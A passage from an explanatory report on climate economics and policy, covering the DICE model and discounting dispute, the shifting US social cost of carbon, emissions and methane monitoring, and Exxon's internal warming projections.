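Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage and T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. Warming of 3°C costs 3.1% of output, and twice as much warming costs four times as much, or 12.5%. Cutting emissions has a cost too:

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and θ is the share it would take to remove them all, about 11% in 2020 and 2.7% by 2100. Because of the exponent, the first cuts are cheap and the last ones expensive. Halving emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, and eliminating them 11%. Both losses come off output:

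Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y

People consume part of Q, the output that remains, and invest the rest, which adds to the capital for the next step. A computer then searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare:

W = Σ L × [c^(1−φ) / (1−φ)] / (1 + ρ)^t

The sum runs over all periods, c is consumption per person, and t is the number of years from the start. The other two symbols express value judgements. φ, which is 1.5, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. ρ, which is 1% a year, discounts the welfare of later generations only because they come later.

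If current policies continue, the model projects 3.8°C of warming by 2100 and a yearly loss of 5% of output. On the path that maximises welfare, warming reaches 2.7°C and the loss is 2.6%. To find the social cost of carbon, the modellers add one tonne of emissions and divide the welfare lost by the welfare that one more dollar of consumption would bring. Under current policies, the result is $61 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

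The model's first version, from 1992, projected the carbon dioxide concentration and temperature of 2015 almost exactly, but Barrage and Nordhaus call its history of output projections "a complete disaster". They now project seven times as much output for 2100 as the 1992 version did, partly because they changed how they compare currencies.

### Discounting and the Nordhaus–Stern dispute

Most of the cost of cutting emissions falls early, and most of the benefit comes decades later. To compare them, economists convert future money into its present value:

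PV = D / (1 + r)^n

PV is the present value, D is the damage, r is the discount rate and n is the number of years. For $100 of damage a century from now:

| Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | $22.56 |
| 3% | $5.20 |
| 5% | $0.76 |

A government that uses the 5% rate should therefore spend no more than 76 cents today to prevent the damage. At 1.5%, it should be willing to spend about thirty times as much to prevent the same damage.

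Economists often calculate the rate with the formula r = ρ + φ × g, where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1%, φ at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus's model of the time used 1.5% for ρ, 2 for φ and about 2% for growth, which gives 5.5%. The $100 of damage is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

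Stern recommended deep cuts straight away, at a cost of around 1% of world output a year, while Nordhaus recommended a carbon price that started low and rose over time. Both accepted the mainstream climate science, though Stern also assumed somewhat larger damages. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his DICE model, the near-term carbon price rose about tenfold, so discounting accounted for much of the difference.

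Stern saw no ethical reason to count people's welfare for less because of when they were born, and his 0.1% allowed only for the chance that humanity might not survive. Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match what investments earn. If ordinary capital returns 5% a year, putting money into a climate project that returns 2% leaves future people poorer than they could have been. But this holds only if someone invests the money elsewhere and passes on the proceeds, and nobody has set up such a fund for the future victims of climate change. Economists can measure the return on capital, but they can't determine by measurement whether it is the right way to weigh one generation against another.

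The choice still dominates the results. Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE-2023 with five constant rates and left its climate equations and damage function alone.

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Warming in 2100 on the best path |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | 3.0°C |
| 4% | $51 | 2.9°C |
| 3% | $87 | 2.6°C |
| 2% | $170 | 2.2°C |
| 1% | $429 | 1.9°C |

Setting a discount rate from market data still requires judgement. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024), the journal version of the work, starts from a safe return of 2% and a premium of 5% for risky investments. It assumes that climate investments share about half of the economy's general risk, so it adds half of the premium, giving a near-term rate of 4.5%. If cutting emissions worked more like insurance, and brought the largest benefits when people were poor, the premium would disappear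 and the rate would start near 2%.

### Inputs that modellers choose

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that the economic models used to estimate the price of carbon are close to useless for policy. He wrote that modellers can choose the discount rate freely and have almost no theory or data behind their damage functions, so they can get nearly any result they want. The precision of the results then gives a false impression of how much is known.

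The way DICE-2023 reaches its damage figure gives him some support. Of the 3.1% loss at 3°C, 1.6 percentage points come from a survey of published studies, which mostly leave out effects such as extreme events, lost species and social unrest. Another 1 point comes from a study of tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly. The remaining 0.5 points are what Barrage and Nordhaus call a "judgmental adjustment" for everything else. They also warn against using the damage function beyond about 4°C.

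The results depend heavily on this equation, which the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the most contested part of the models. When Barrage and Nordhaus tried a damage function from a more pessimistic survey, with a 9% loss at 3°C, the social cost of carbon more than doubled to $132, and the best path kept warming to 1.9°C. *The mortality cost of carbon* added deaths from heat to the 2016 version of DICE and kept its other assumptions, which raised the social cost of carbon from $37 to $258. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* bases that conclusion on an older version of DICE with different damage estimates. In *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, the best level of warming in 2100 ranges from 1.1°C to 3.5°C, depending on the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions.

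The modellers reply that they simplify the world on purpose. Barrage and Nordhaus argue that a simple model can show how a trade-off works, and that researchers can run a small one many times to see how uncertain the answer is. Defenders also point out that a regulator has to decide anyway, and one who refuses to estimate the damage in effect counts it as zero. Pindyck would not count it as zero either. He favoured a carbon price, but wanted to base it on experts' opinions about the chance of a catastrophe.

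*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that DICE is built to treat every cut in emissions as a loss to the economy, when much of the spending becomes someone else's income. This is only partly convincing, because workers who build wind farms cannot build something else at the same time. A more important problem is that DICE leaves out the effect of policy on innovation. The model assumes that the price of the technology that replaces fossil fuels falls by 1% a year until 2050 whatever governments do, although Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge overwhelming evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulations. That response, in solar panels for example, has greatly lowered the cost of limiting warming.

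### The official American figure

American agencies compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, so the value they put on a tonne of carbon dioxide can affect the case for a rule. They began to estimate this value after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the benefit of lower emissions was not zero. In 2010 an interagency working group published the first government-wide values, averaging the results of DICE and two similar models.

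| Period | Value per tonne | Main discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $21 for emissions in 2010 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Obama, by 2016 | $36 for 2015, $42 for 2020 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Trump, 2017–2020 | $1 to $7 | 7% and 3% | United States only |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 for 2020 | 3% | Worldwide |
| EPA under Biden, 2023 | $190 for 2020 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Trump, from 2025 | No standard figure | None | None |

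The increases under Obama followed new versions of the three models, according to Global ELR's *Social Cost of Carbon*. They reflected changes in the modelling, not in policy. Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) explains that the Biden administration arrived at the 2021 figure of $51 by adjusting the Obama figure for inflation.

#### Counting only American damage

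The first Trump administration kept the same models but made two accounting changes, neither prompted by a discovery about the climate. Leaving out damage abroad cut the estimated social cost of carbon from roughly $50 to $7 at a 3% discount rate. Using a 7% rate as well cut it to $1.

American firms and consumers pay for American rules, which is an argument for counting only domestic damage. But the United States is also harmed by other countries' emissions, and if every government ignored the harm it does abroad, all of them would cut too little. The domestic figure is the value of b that a free rider would use in the signing test, because it counts only what a country gains from cutting its own emissions.

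#### The 2023 revision

The new figure came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) followed the National Academies' 2017 advice and rebuilt the estimate in four parts. The agency took new projections of population, income and emissions, ran them through an up-to-date climate model, applied three damage functions, and discounted the results at rates that start at 1.5%, 2% or 2.5% and change over time. It then averaged across the damage functions. For 2020 emissions, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $340 at the lowest starting rate, $190 at the middle one and $120 at the highest.

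National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) objected that EPA's social cost of carbon had more than tripled even though the agency now assumed less than a third of the future emissions it had before, and that EPA never showed how much each change had contributed. The second objection is fair, but the first is weaker because the social cost of carbon measures the effect of one extra tonne, not the effect of total emissions. In DICE-2023, moving from current policies to the best path cuts emissions in 2100 by almost three-quarters but lowers the 2020 value only from $61 to $53.

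The old and new tables share a 2.5% discount rate, which allows a rough breakdown of the increase from $51 to $190. The working group's values for 2020 were $51 at 3% and $76 at 2.5%, while EPA's were $120 at 2.5% and $190 at 2%. At the shared rate, the new methods multiplied the value by about 1.6. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% in the old table and from 2.5% to 2% in the new one multiplied it by about 2.4. The lower discount rate therefore raised the figure more than all the other changes combined. The split is approximate because EPA's rates change over time, while the working group's were constant.

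The lower rate was not simply a political choice. *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, from Resources for the Future, the research institute that supplied some of EPA's methods, points out that officials had calculated the 3% rate in 2003 and that market interest rates had fallen since. EPA had thus followed Nordhaus's principle of using market rates and arrived much closer to Stern's number. But it used returns on safe government bonds, whereas Nordhaus includes part of the higher return on risky investments, and interest rates alone cannot show which choice is right.

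#### From a low figure to none

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group, revoked its decisions and told EPA to reconsider whether to use the measure at all. ProPublica's *Trump Order Shifts the Financial Burden of Climate Change Onto Individuals* traces the order to a policy plan from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In May a White House memo told agencies to stop counting climate damage in their rules unless the law plainly required it. Telegraph India's *Carbon ostrich of climate change economics* reported that Jeffrey Clark, who wrote the memo, cited uncertainty over "whether and to what degree" people were changing the climate. The administration had thus returned to disputing the cause of climate change, whereas the first Trump administration had disputed how to count the damage.

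In February 2026 EPA reversed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which had been the basis for its power to regulate them, according to Fair Observer's *Undoing the Endangerment Finding*. In September it repealed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants and proposed to rescind the rest. In October the administration decided to rescind the 2024 limits on methane from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). EPA had published its $190 estimate in its analysis for that methane rule. The federal government now has no standard value for a tonne of carbon dioxide, though the Institute for Policy Integrity, an advocacy group, still recommends EPA's numbers to other decision-makers.

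#### Effects on regulation

Agencies used the social cost of carbon in more than 150 regulatory actions, according to the US Government Accountability Office, including standards for cars, appliances and power plants, but its effect on their decisions is harder to show. The economists Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined all the economically significant federal rules from 2008 into the early 2010s and found that including the social cost of carbon hardly ever changed whether an agency's preferred policy looked better than doing nothing. They published their study in 2015, when the value was still around $40. A value of $190 could have mattered more if it had lasted.

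Even a rule with a strong economic case might never take effect. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan aimed to cut power-plant emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030, but legal challenges stopped it. The country still met the goal years early because cheaper natural gas and renewables replaced coal, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026).

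### Models for negotiators and the public

DICE is a tool for economists, whereas anyone can use C-ROADS, which the non-profit Climate Interactive developed with researchers at MIT. The user types in a pledge for a country or bloc and sees the resulting temperature and sea level about a second later. American negotiators used it around the time of the Copenhagen conference. A companion model, En-ROADS, came out in 2019 and covers policies such as carbon prices, efficiency standards and subsidies. Its developers have demonstrated it to members of the US Congress and to business leaders.

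Most people encounter C-ROADS through a role-play called World Climate. Players represent the United States, the EU, China, India and two groups of other countries, and try to agree on cuts that keep warming well below 2°C. In the organisers' experience, the first offers always fall short. They often lead to about 3.3°C of warming, much like the real pledges after Paris. The players see that result, ask why, and negotiate again. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries took part between August 2015 and May 2018.

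Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed people before and after 39 of these sessions. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% gave usable answers. The share who knew that human activity causes climate change rose from 74% to 85%. The share who understood that carbon dioxide keeps building up as long as emissions exceed what nature removes rose from 33% to 50%. Participants also felt more urgency and a little more hope, and were more inclined to act. Americans who opposed government regulation gained about as much as other participants, which is encouraging because American opinion on the climate is strongly divided by politics.

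However, the average effects were small, and the study had no comparison group. It measured people's intentions at most a few days after the session, and several of its authors had helped build the model or the game. People whose sense of urgency or hope increased were more likely to say they would act, but people who learned more about the climate were not. The 27-country test of messages about the scientific consensus had a similar result.

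The game also leaves out much of what makes the real talks hard. C-ROADS calculates a pledge's effect on the climate but not its cost to the country that makes it. A student who plays China can halve its emissions without closing a mine or facing objections from a finance ministry. In terms of the signing test, the exercise improves p and sets c close to zero.

No published study appears to have traced a clause in a climate treaty to C-ROADS or En-ROADS. The models may still have had an effect, since a model could influence a delegation's private advice without this showing in the text. But researchers can point to such an influence in the negotiations over acid rain and seabed mining, and have nothing comparable for the climate talks.

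### Whether the dispute moved to the assumptions

Economists who agreed on the warming went on to argue about discount rates and damage functions, and the first Trump administration eliminated most of the official damage estimate by changing just two inputs. Estimates that use the same assumptions have come much closer together. At a 2% discount rate, DICE-2023 gives $170 per ton of carbon dioxide and the EPA gives $190, although the EPA used different damage functions. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both estimates leave out many kinds of damage.

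Quarrels over assumptions cannot explain why governments did so little, because the models all supported doing more, though they differed on how much. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that existing policies worldwide amount to an average carbon price of about $6 a tonne. Even with a 5% discount rate, the least favourable to early action that they tried, the optimal price in their DICE-2023 model reaches $58 by 2040, compared with $7 under current policies. A government that sided with Nordhaus against Stern on every point would still have had to do far more than most governments did.

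DICE also estimates the world's gain from the best policy at $107 trillion in present value, or 1.7% of all future consumption. The combined result in the signing test is therefore positive, and in principle the winners could compensate the losers. This assumes that every country joins and charges the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call "optimistic in the extreme". Because DICE treats the world as a single economy, it leaves out free riders, oil exporters and veto players. It can show that a bargain is worth having but not who should pay for it, which is what governments mostly argue about in the climate talks.

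Governments did not base their temperature goals on this kind of calculation. When they adopted the Paris Agreement, the best path in DICE led to more than 3°C of warming, but they chose a goal of well below 2°C. Larger and more detailed models had more influence because they were used for a narrower question, which was how to meet a given temperature limit at the lowest cost. The 2050 date for net zero, which Britain and many other countries adopted, came from these models' scenarios.

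In 2009, for similar reasons, the British government had stopped using the social cost of carbon to appraise policies. Estimates of the damage were very uncertain, so it switched to values based on the cost of meeting its own emission targets. Officials could then assess a road or a power station without settling the discounting dispute, but only because Parliament had set the targets in law the year before.

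## Measuring emissions, from national reports to satellites

Once a government has a target, other governments will want to check whether it is meeting that target. Climate negotiators call this work monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV), and it is part of the cost t in the signing test. The tools have improved greatly since the 1992 convention, especially for methane, which leaks from gas wells, coal mines and landfills and is also emitted by cattle. Methane causes about a third of current warming but breaks down after roughly a decade, so cutting it slows warming quickly.

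### How to count an invisible gas

Most national figures come from inventories, which are calculations. Statisticians multiply the amount of each activity by an emission factor, the average amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases:

E = A × EF

Emissions (E) equal activity (A) multiplied by an emission factor (EF). In the IPCC's standard tables, a common grade of coal releases 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of energy, so a country that burns a million gigajoules of it emits about 94,600 tonnes. This method works well where fuel records are good, because nearly all the carbon in a burned fuel ends up in the air.

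But either input can be wrong. Dabo Guan and colleagues reported in 2012 that China's provincial energy statistics implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide for 2010 than its national statistics did. In 2015, Zhu Liu and colleagues tested Chinese coal and found that its emission factor was about 40% below the IPCC's default. Methane emissions are even harder to estimate, because leaks depend on faults that fuel records don't capture. In 2018, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues combined ground measurements with aircraft surveys and estimated that the American oil and gas industry released about 60% more methane than the EPA's inventory showed.

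A monitor inside a chimney measures the concentration of a gas and the flow rate of the exhaust, which together give the mass released each hour without an emission factor. The United States has required these monitors on large power stations since the 1990s, but they can't measure emissions from leaking valves, landfills or cattle. Katherine Ackerman and Eric Sundquist compared two federal data sets on power station emissions in 2004. The national totals differed by 3.5%, while the figures for individual plants differed by about 17% on average. The totals agree closely enough to check a national cap, but the plant figures are a weak basis for fining a company.

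Satellites measure methane indirectly. The gas absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so an instrument in orbit can estimate from reflected sunlight how much extra methane is in the air below. One common method then converts the plume into a rate:

Q = M × U / L

The emission rate of a methane source can be estimated as Q = MU/L, where Q is the emission rate, M is the mass of extra methane in the plume, U is the wind speed and L is the length of the plume. Suppose a plume one kilometre long contains 300 kg of extra methane and the wind speed is 3 metres per second. The estimate is then 0.9 kg a second, or 3,240 kg an hour. If the wind speed was actually 4 metres per second, the estimate should have been 4,320 kg an hour. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* describes a test in which researchers released known amounts of methane at five sites and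 measured them from space, the air and the ground. The results differed by up to a factor of ten.

| Method | Methane it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-area satellites | Regional totals, and single plumes above about 10,000 kg an hour | Most individual leaks |
| Targeted satellites | Sources above about 100 kg an hour, traced to a facility | Smaller leaks, and places they are not pointed at |
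| Aircraft | Smaller sources than satellites can, and totals for groups of sites | Anything between flights |
| Ground sensors and handheld tools | From 0.1 kg an hour for the most sensitive | Anything beyond the site |

According to UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025), satellites also have trouble with cloud, snow, mountains and open water, and most pass over at around noon. The 100 kg threshold may be a bigger limitation. Fixed sensors at 940 American oil and gas facilities indicated that sources below 100 kg an hour release 80–90% of the methane. But an aircraft survey of New Mexico's part of the Permian Basin, a large oil region, attributed about half of the emissions (range 37–73%) to very large sources. The studies used different instruments at different sites, so it is still unclear what share of emissions satellites can detect.

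The Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, launched MethaneSAT in 2024 to close part of this gap by measuring methane from whole oil and gas regions, including the many small sources that targeted satellites miss. It covered about 23 regions in 16 countries, which produce roughly a third of the world's oil and gas, before its operators lost contact with it in mid-2025. Researchers are still processing its data.

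Climate TRACE, a coalition that former US vice president Al Gore helped to found, estimates emissions from individual power plants, ships, mines and other sources. It measures little carbon dioxide directly. For some power plants, its software detects vapour from the cooling towers in satellite images, estimates how much the plant is running, and applies an emission factor. This is still an inventory, but outsiders can compile it without the government's consent. Where the images show nothing useful, the coalition uses averages, so its figure for a country can be sound even when its figure for a single plant is poor.

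### The dispute over checking at Copenhagen

Much of this was unavailable in 2009, when the United States and China argued about who should check China's emissions. China had offered to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. Outsiders judging its success would have to trust both its energy statistics and its GDP figures. On 17 December Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, offered American help in raising $100bn a year for developing countries if all major economies opened their efforts to scrutiny. Chinese officials replied that they would enforce their own target and that outside inspection would infringe China's sovereignty. An AI inspector that revealed only whether China had met the target might have eased that objection.

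The leaders still reached a compromise. Under the Copenhagen Accord, developing countries would check their own actions, report every two years and accept "international consultations and analysis" that respected their sovereignty. A year later, the Cancún conference turned this into a procedure in which experts would read each report and question the government, but could not punish it.

Governments thus settled the main verification dispute within a year, but no binding cap on either country followed. The US Senate gave up on a bill to cap emissions in July 2010, seven months after China accepted some outside review. China had also objected to the emissions targets themselves. Mark Lynas, who attended the leaders' talks as an adviser to the Maldives, reported that the Chinese delegation insisted on deleting the rich countries' own goal of an 80% cut by 2050. That goal placed no direct duty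 on China, but combined with a global goal of halving emissions, it would have let anyone calculate how much all other countries could emit.

Verification can be decisive when both sides want a deal, because it removes the fear of being cheated. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing about inspections for a ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 they agreed to ban only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, leaving underground tests out. At Copenhagen, neither of the two largest emitters was willing to accept a binding cap, however well the other's emissions could be verified.

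### What governments report under Paris

The Paris Agreement left national targets non-binding but made reporting a legal duty. Each party must publish a biennial transparency report with its emissions inventory and progress towards its pledge, though the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. Experts review the reports, but the review must not intrude on a country's affairs or punish it. The Cancún agreements set similar limits.

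The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Fewer than half of the parties met the deadline, though more than 100 had filed by late 2025. China and the United States, then still under President Biden, sent theirs, while India filed a report under the older, less demanding rules. Developing countries that lack the capacity may report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven and cover fewer years.

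These allowances leave large gaps. Ember, an energy research group, estimates that coal mines released 34.7 million tonnes of methane in 2023. Because many governments report infrequently, 89% of this methane did not appear in any report to the UN convention for that year, according to New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026). A few countries account for most of these emissions.

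### Satellite alerts and who answers them

A government that receives a report about its own methane leaks has a simpler task than one negotiating a treaty. It needs nobody else's agreement, the repair is often cheap, and the gas it saves can be sold. UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO) has tested how governments respond to such reports. Since 2023, its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) has told governments and companies about large leaks free of charge.

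*Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, an International Energy Agency guide for governments, explains how a methane alert is produced. Wide-area satellites first show where methane is unusually high, and sharper ones, with pixels about 30 metres across, then locate the source. An AI program scans each new image for possible plumes. At least two specialists check every candidate separately, looking for cloud, smoke and other false signals and comparing the plume with the wind direction. Analysts match it to a facility and a likely operator. The UN's International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO) then emails the government a report with the place, time and estimated rate, usually one to seven days after the satellite passes over.

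The email goes to a "focal point", a contact the government has nominated. If there is none, it goes to the country's representative at UNEP, in the hope that they will pass it on. IMEO also alerts the company directly if it belongs to UNEP's voluntary reporting partnership. After 30 days, IMEO publicly reports the plume and whether anyone has replied.

The table combines figures from UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024), the 2025 edition of *An Eye on Methane*, a June press release by UNEP (2026), and a November press release that Business News This Week ran as *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026).

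| Date | Alerts sent so far | Share answered | Leaks confirmed as fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,200 | About 1% | 6 |
| 2025 edition | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | Over 40 |
| November 2026 | No new figure | No new figure | 46 |

Some of the jump from 1% to 12% may come from a change in counting. IMEO used to send an alert for each plume, so one leaking pipe could generate several. In 2025 it began to group plumes by source, and it now calculates the share of sources in the past 12 months' alerts for which it received a reply.

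A reply counts if the government or company explains what happened, even if nobody has fixed anything. The 2025 edition lists more than 900 sources without a reply, which implies a little over 1,000 sources in total and about 120 replies. IMEO confirmed 19 fixes between the 2024 and 2025 editions, or roughly 2% of sources. The share is approximate because some of those fixes followed alerts from earlier years. A few fixes were modest. In Libya, for example, wind had blown out a gas flare, and the operator relit it about four hours later.

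Recipients' ignorance of the leaks does not explain most of the failures to answer methane alerts. Argus Media reported that recipients had acknowledged 43% of 1,225 notifications in 2024, far more than received a substantive reply. Lack of equipment is an obstacle in some countries, but Yemen's national oil company has no methane detectors and still investigates every alert. In Kazakhstan, workers found a leaking valve by sight, sound, smell and soap foam, then replaced it. The United States has nominated focal points, but its response rate was 2%, according to *Big Oil’s Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*, which cites UNEP and was published by Earthworks, a group that campaigns against the industry.

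Operators or officials respond about nearly a third of the sources in countries whose governments have nominated a focal point, compared with 2% in the 14 countries without one. The IEA takes this as evidence that focal points work. They probably help, but a government that intends to respond is also more likely to nominate someone, so the comparison exaggerates the effect.

Legal power seems to matter too. Argentina's constitution gives the provinces ownership of their natural resources, and provincial officials have answered every alert. In Neuquén, an alert led inspectors to a site where the operator had been releasing gas unburnt, contrary to its reports. The authorities pressed the operator to fix this, and satellites have since detected a working flare and no more plumes. The IEA guide therefore advises governments to give focal points clear authority to demand answers and repairs.

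According to UNEP's November figures, the total methane addressed by these repairs is equivalent to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. Converted at the rate UNEP used for its five latest cases, that is about 1.3 million tonnes of methane, while the energy sector emits nearly 150 million tonnes a year. IEA's *Tackling methane emissions would strengthen energy security amid crisis* (2026) found no sign that methane emissions from fossil fuels were falling worldwide.

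This record is strong evidence that accurate, free information often goes unused, even when acting on it costs little. It is weaker evidence about vested interests, because nobody profits from a leaking valve, and many of the recipients may have had no duty to reply and more urgent things to do.

### Monitoring with penalties behind it

The effects of monitoring are clearer in China, where local officials once ran the air quality stations while their superiors judged them partly on the results. From 2012 the central government automated the stations in stages. A 2022 study by Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared the readings just before and after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, a form of fine dust, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, because the earlier figures had been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased once people saw the new figures.

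Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng found that new pollution monitors also led local governments to take more action against nearby polluters, and that pollution fell. The effect came mainly from officials whose career prospects depended on their performance.

In a nationwide experiment published in 2024, Mark Buntaine and colleagues separated the effect of emissions data from the effect of pressure to act on it. About 25,000 large Chinese plants have automatic monitors whose readings are public. The researchers randomly assigned plants that broke pollution limits to different treatments. Volunteers complained to the regulator about some plants publicly on social media, complained about others privately, and did nothing about the rest. Public complaints reduced violations by 62% and air emissions by about 12%, while private complaints had smaller effects. Every plant in the experiment already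 had a monitor, so publishing the readings had not been enough to prevent many violations. The complaints worked because regulators could inspect and punish the plants, and public posts made it awkward for regulators to do nothing.

An experiment in Surat, an industrial city in India, separated the effect of penalties from that of monitoring. Greenstone and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to install monitors at about 300 factories, then randomly assigned half of them to a market for particulate pollution. Those factories needed a permit for every unit they emitted and lost money from a deposit if they held too few permits. They emitted 20–30% less than the other factories, which had the same monitors but remained under the ordinary rules.

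Monitoring with penalties does not always work. Valerie Karplus and colleagues compared sulphur dioxide readings from Chinese power stations with satellite data after the government tightened the limits in 2014. Plants in the regions with the strictest limits reported large reductions that the satellite data did not confirm, which suggests that some operators had falsified their readings.

In both countries, the government already wanted cleaner air and had power over the polluters. Measurement helped it find offenders and control its own officials. There is no world government with such power over countries that emit more than they pledged, and the expert reviews under the Paris Agreement do not provide it.

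### Attempts to switch measurement off

In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending most of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects yearly emissions data from more than 8,000 American facilities and suppliers. The proposal would drop 46 of the program's 47 categories and delay reporting for the remaining one, part of the natural gas industry, until 2034. It would also shut down the electronic system that receives the data and end record-keeping requirements, according to Holland & Hart's *EPA Proposes Sweeping Rollback Of Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025).

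CBS News' *Trump administration plans to end EPA's greenhouse gas tracking program* reports that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, argued that the programme was not directly related to any potential regulation and had no material benefit for health or the environment. He expected companies to save up to $2.4bn. Holland & Hart give the period as ten years, which makes the saving about $30,000 a year for each facility. Zeldin's claim about regulation became more accurate in February 2026, when the EPA reversed its 2009 endangerment finding. National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026) explains that this decision also ended the limits on vehicle emissions and manufacturers' duty to report them.

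Other measurements came under threat at the same time. In April 2025, the United States failed to send its yearly emissions inventory to the UN, although the EPA had compiled it. The Environmental Defense Fund obtained a copy through a freedom of information request. The White House's budget request for 2026 also proposed ending two NASA missions that measure carbon dioxide from orbit.

Many of the companies that would have saved money asked the EPA to keep all or part of the reporting programme. They told the agency that they used its data to comply with foreign laws and to show customers that American products had low emissions, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that oil and gas companies wanted to keep the federal system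 but weaken its methane rules. An industry can therefore oppose a limit on its emissions and still want official figures, especially if it has some say in how the government calculates them.

The programme still existed in November 2026 but had no new data. The EPA had twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, most recently to 10 March 2027, only three weeks before the 2026 figures are due. The agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and its reporting software was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the second delay, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. New York has created its own reporting programme, partly to protect against a federal repeal. New Jersey's rules for gas utilities rely on the federal measurement methods and could become unusable if the EPA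 abolishes them.

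## How fossil fuel interests grew and what they did with the science

From 1977, Exxon's scientists told its executives in private briefings that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and from the early 1980s they projected by how much. Exxon then spent years arguing in public that nobody could know. A government may distrust the sender of a satellite alert, but Exxon's executives had no such excuse, because the warnings came from their own staff. A party can therefore have excellent information and still oppose a limit.

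### Exxon's own projections

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 testable projections of future temperature. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly with university colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

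The researchers digitised the old graphs and compared each projection with the temperatures measured from its publication up to 2019. They used the same two tests as Hausfather's study of mainstream models, the first on warming per decade and the second on warming per unit of forcing. A projection passed if it matched the observations within a 95% margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. The often-quoted range of 63–83% comes from the first test. The lower figure is 10 out of 16, and the upper figure is 10 out of 12, which counts each graph or table only once.

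They also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no warming)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no change scores zero. Exxon's projections scored 67% on average, and those from its own models scored 72%, compared with 69% for independent projections of the period. Exxon projected average warming of 0.20°C per decade, and the independent work projected 0.19°C. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and did worse than assuming no change. But an internal briefing from 1982, marked as proprietary, included a projection that scored 82%.

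Company scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median answer was the year 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC announced a discernible human influence in 1995.

#### The company's reply

Exxon does not dispute these numbers. According to Scientific American, its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists and that it had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. In a longer statement in Common Dreams, he accused critics of presenting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Exxon also won a 2019 court case in New York in which it was accused of misleading people about climate change, according to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*.

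The published papers weaken the claim that Exxon hid its science, since anyone with access to a good library could read them. They also confirm that the company had the information. Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the University of Miami's record of the study lists the Rockefeller Family Fund among its funders. These ties are a reason to check the study carefully, but the projections and the temperature records are public.

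### What the companies told the public

An internal Exxon memo of 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to reveal the difference between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C. The formula for climate sensitivity gives about 1.2°C (3 × log₂(600/450)).

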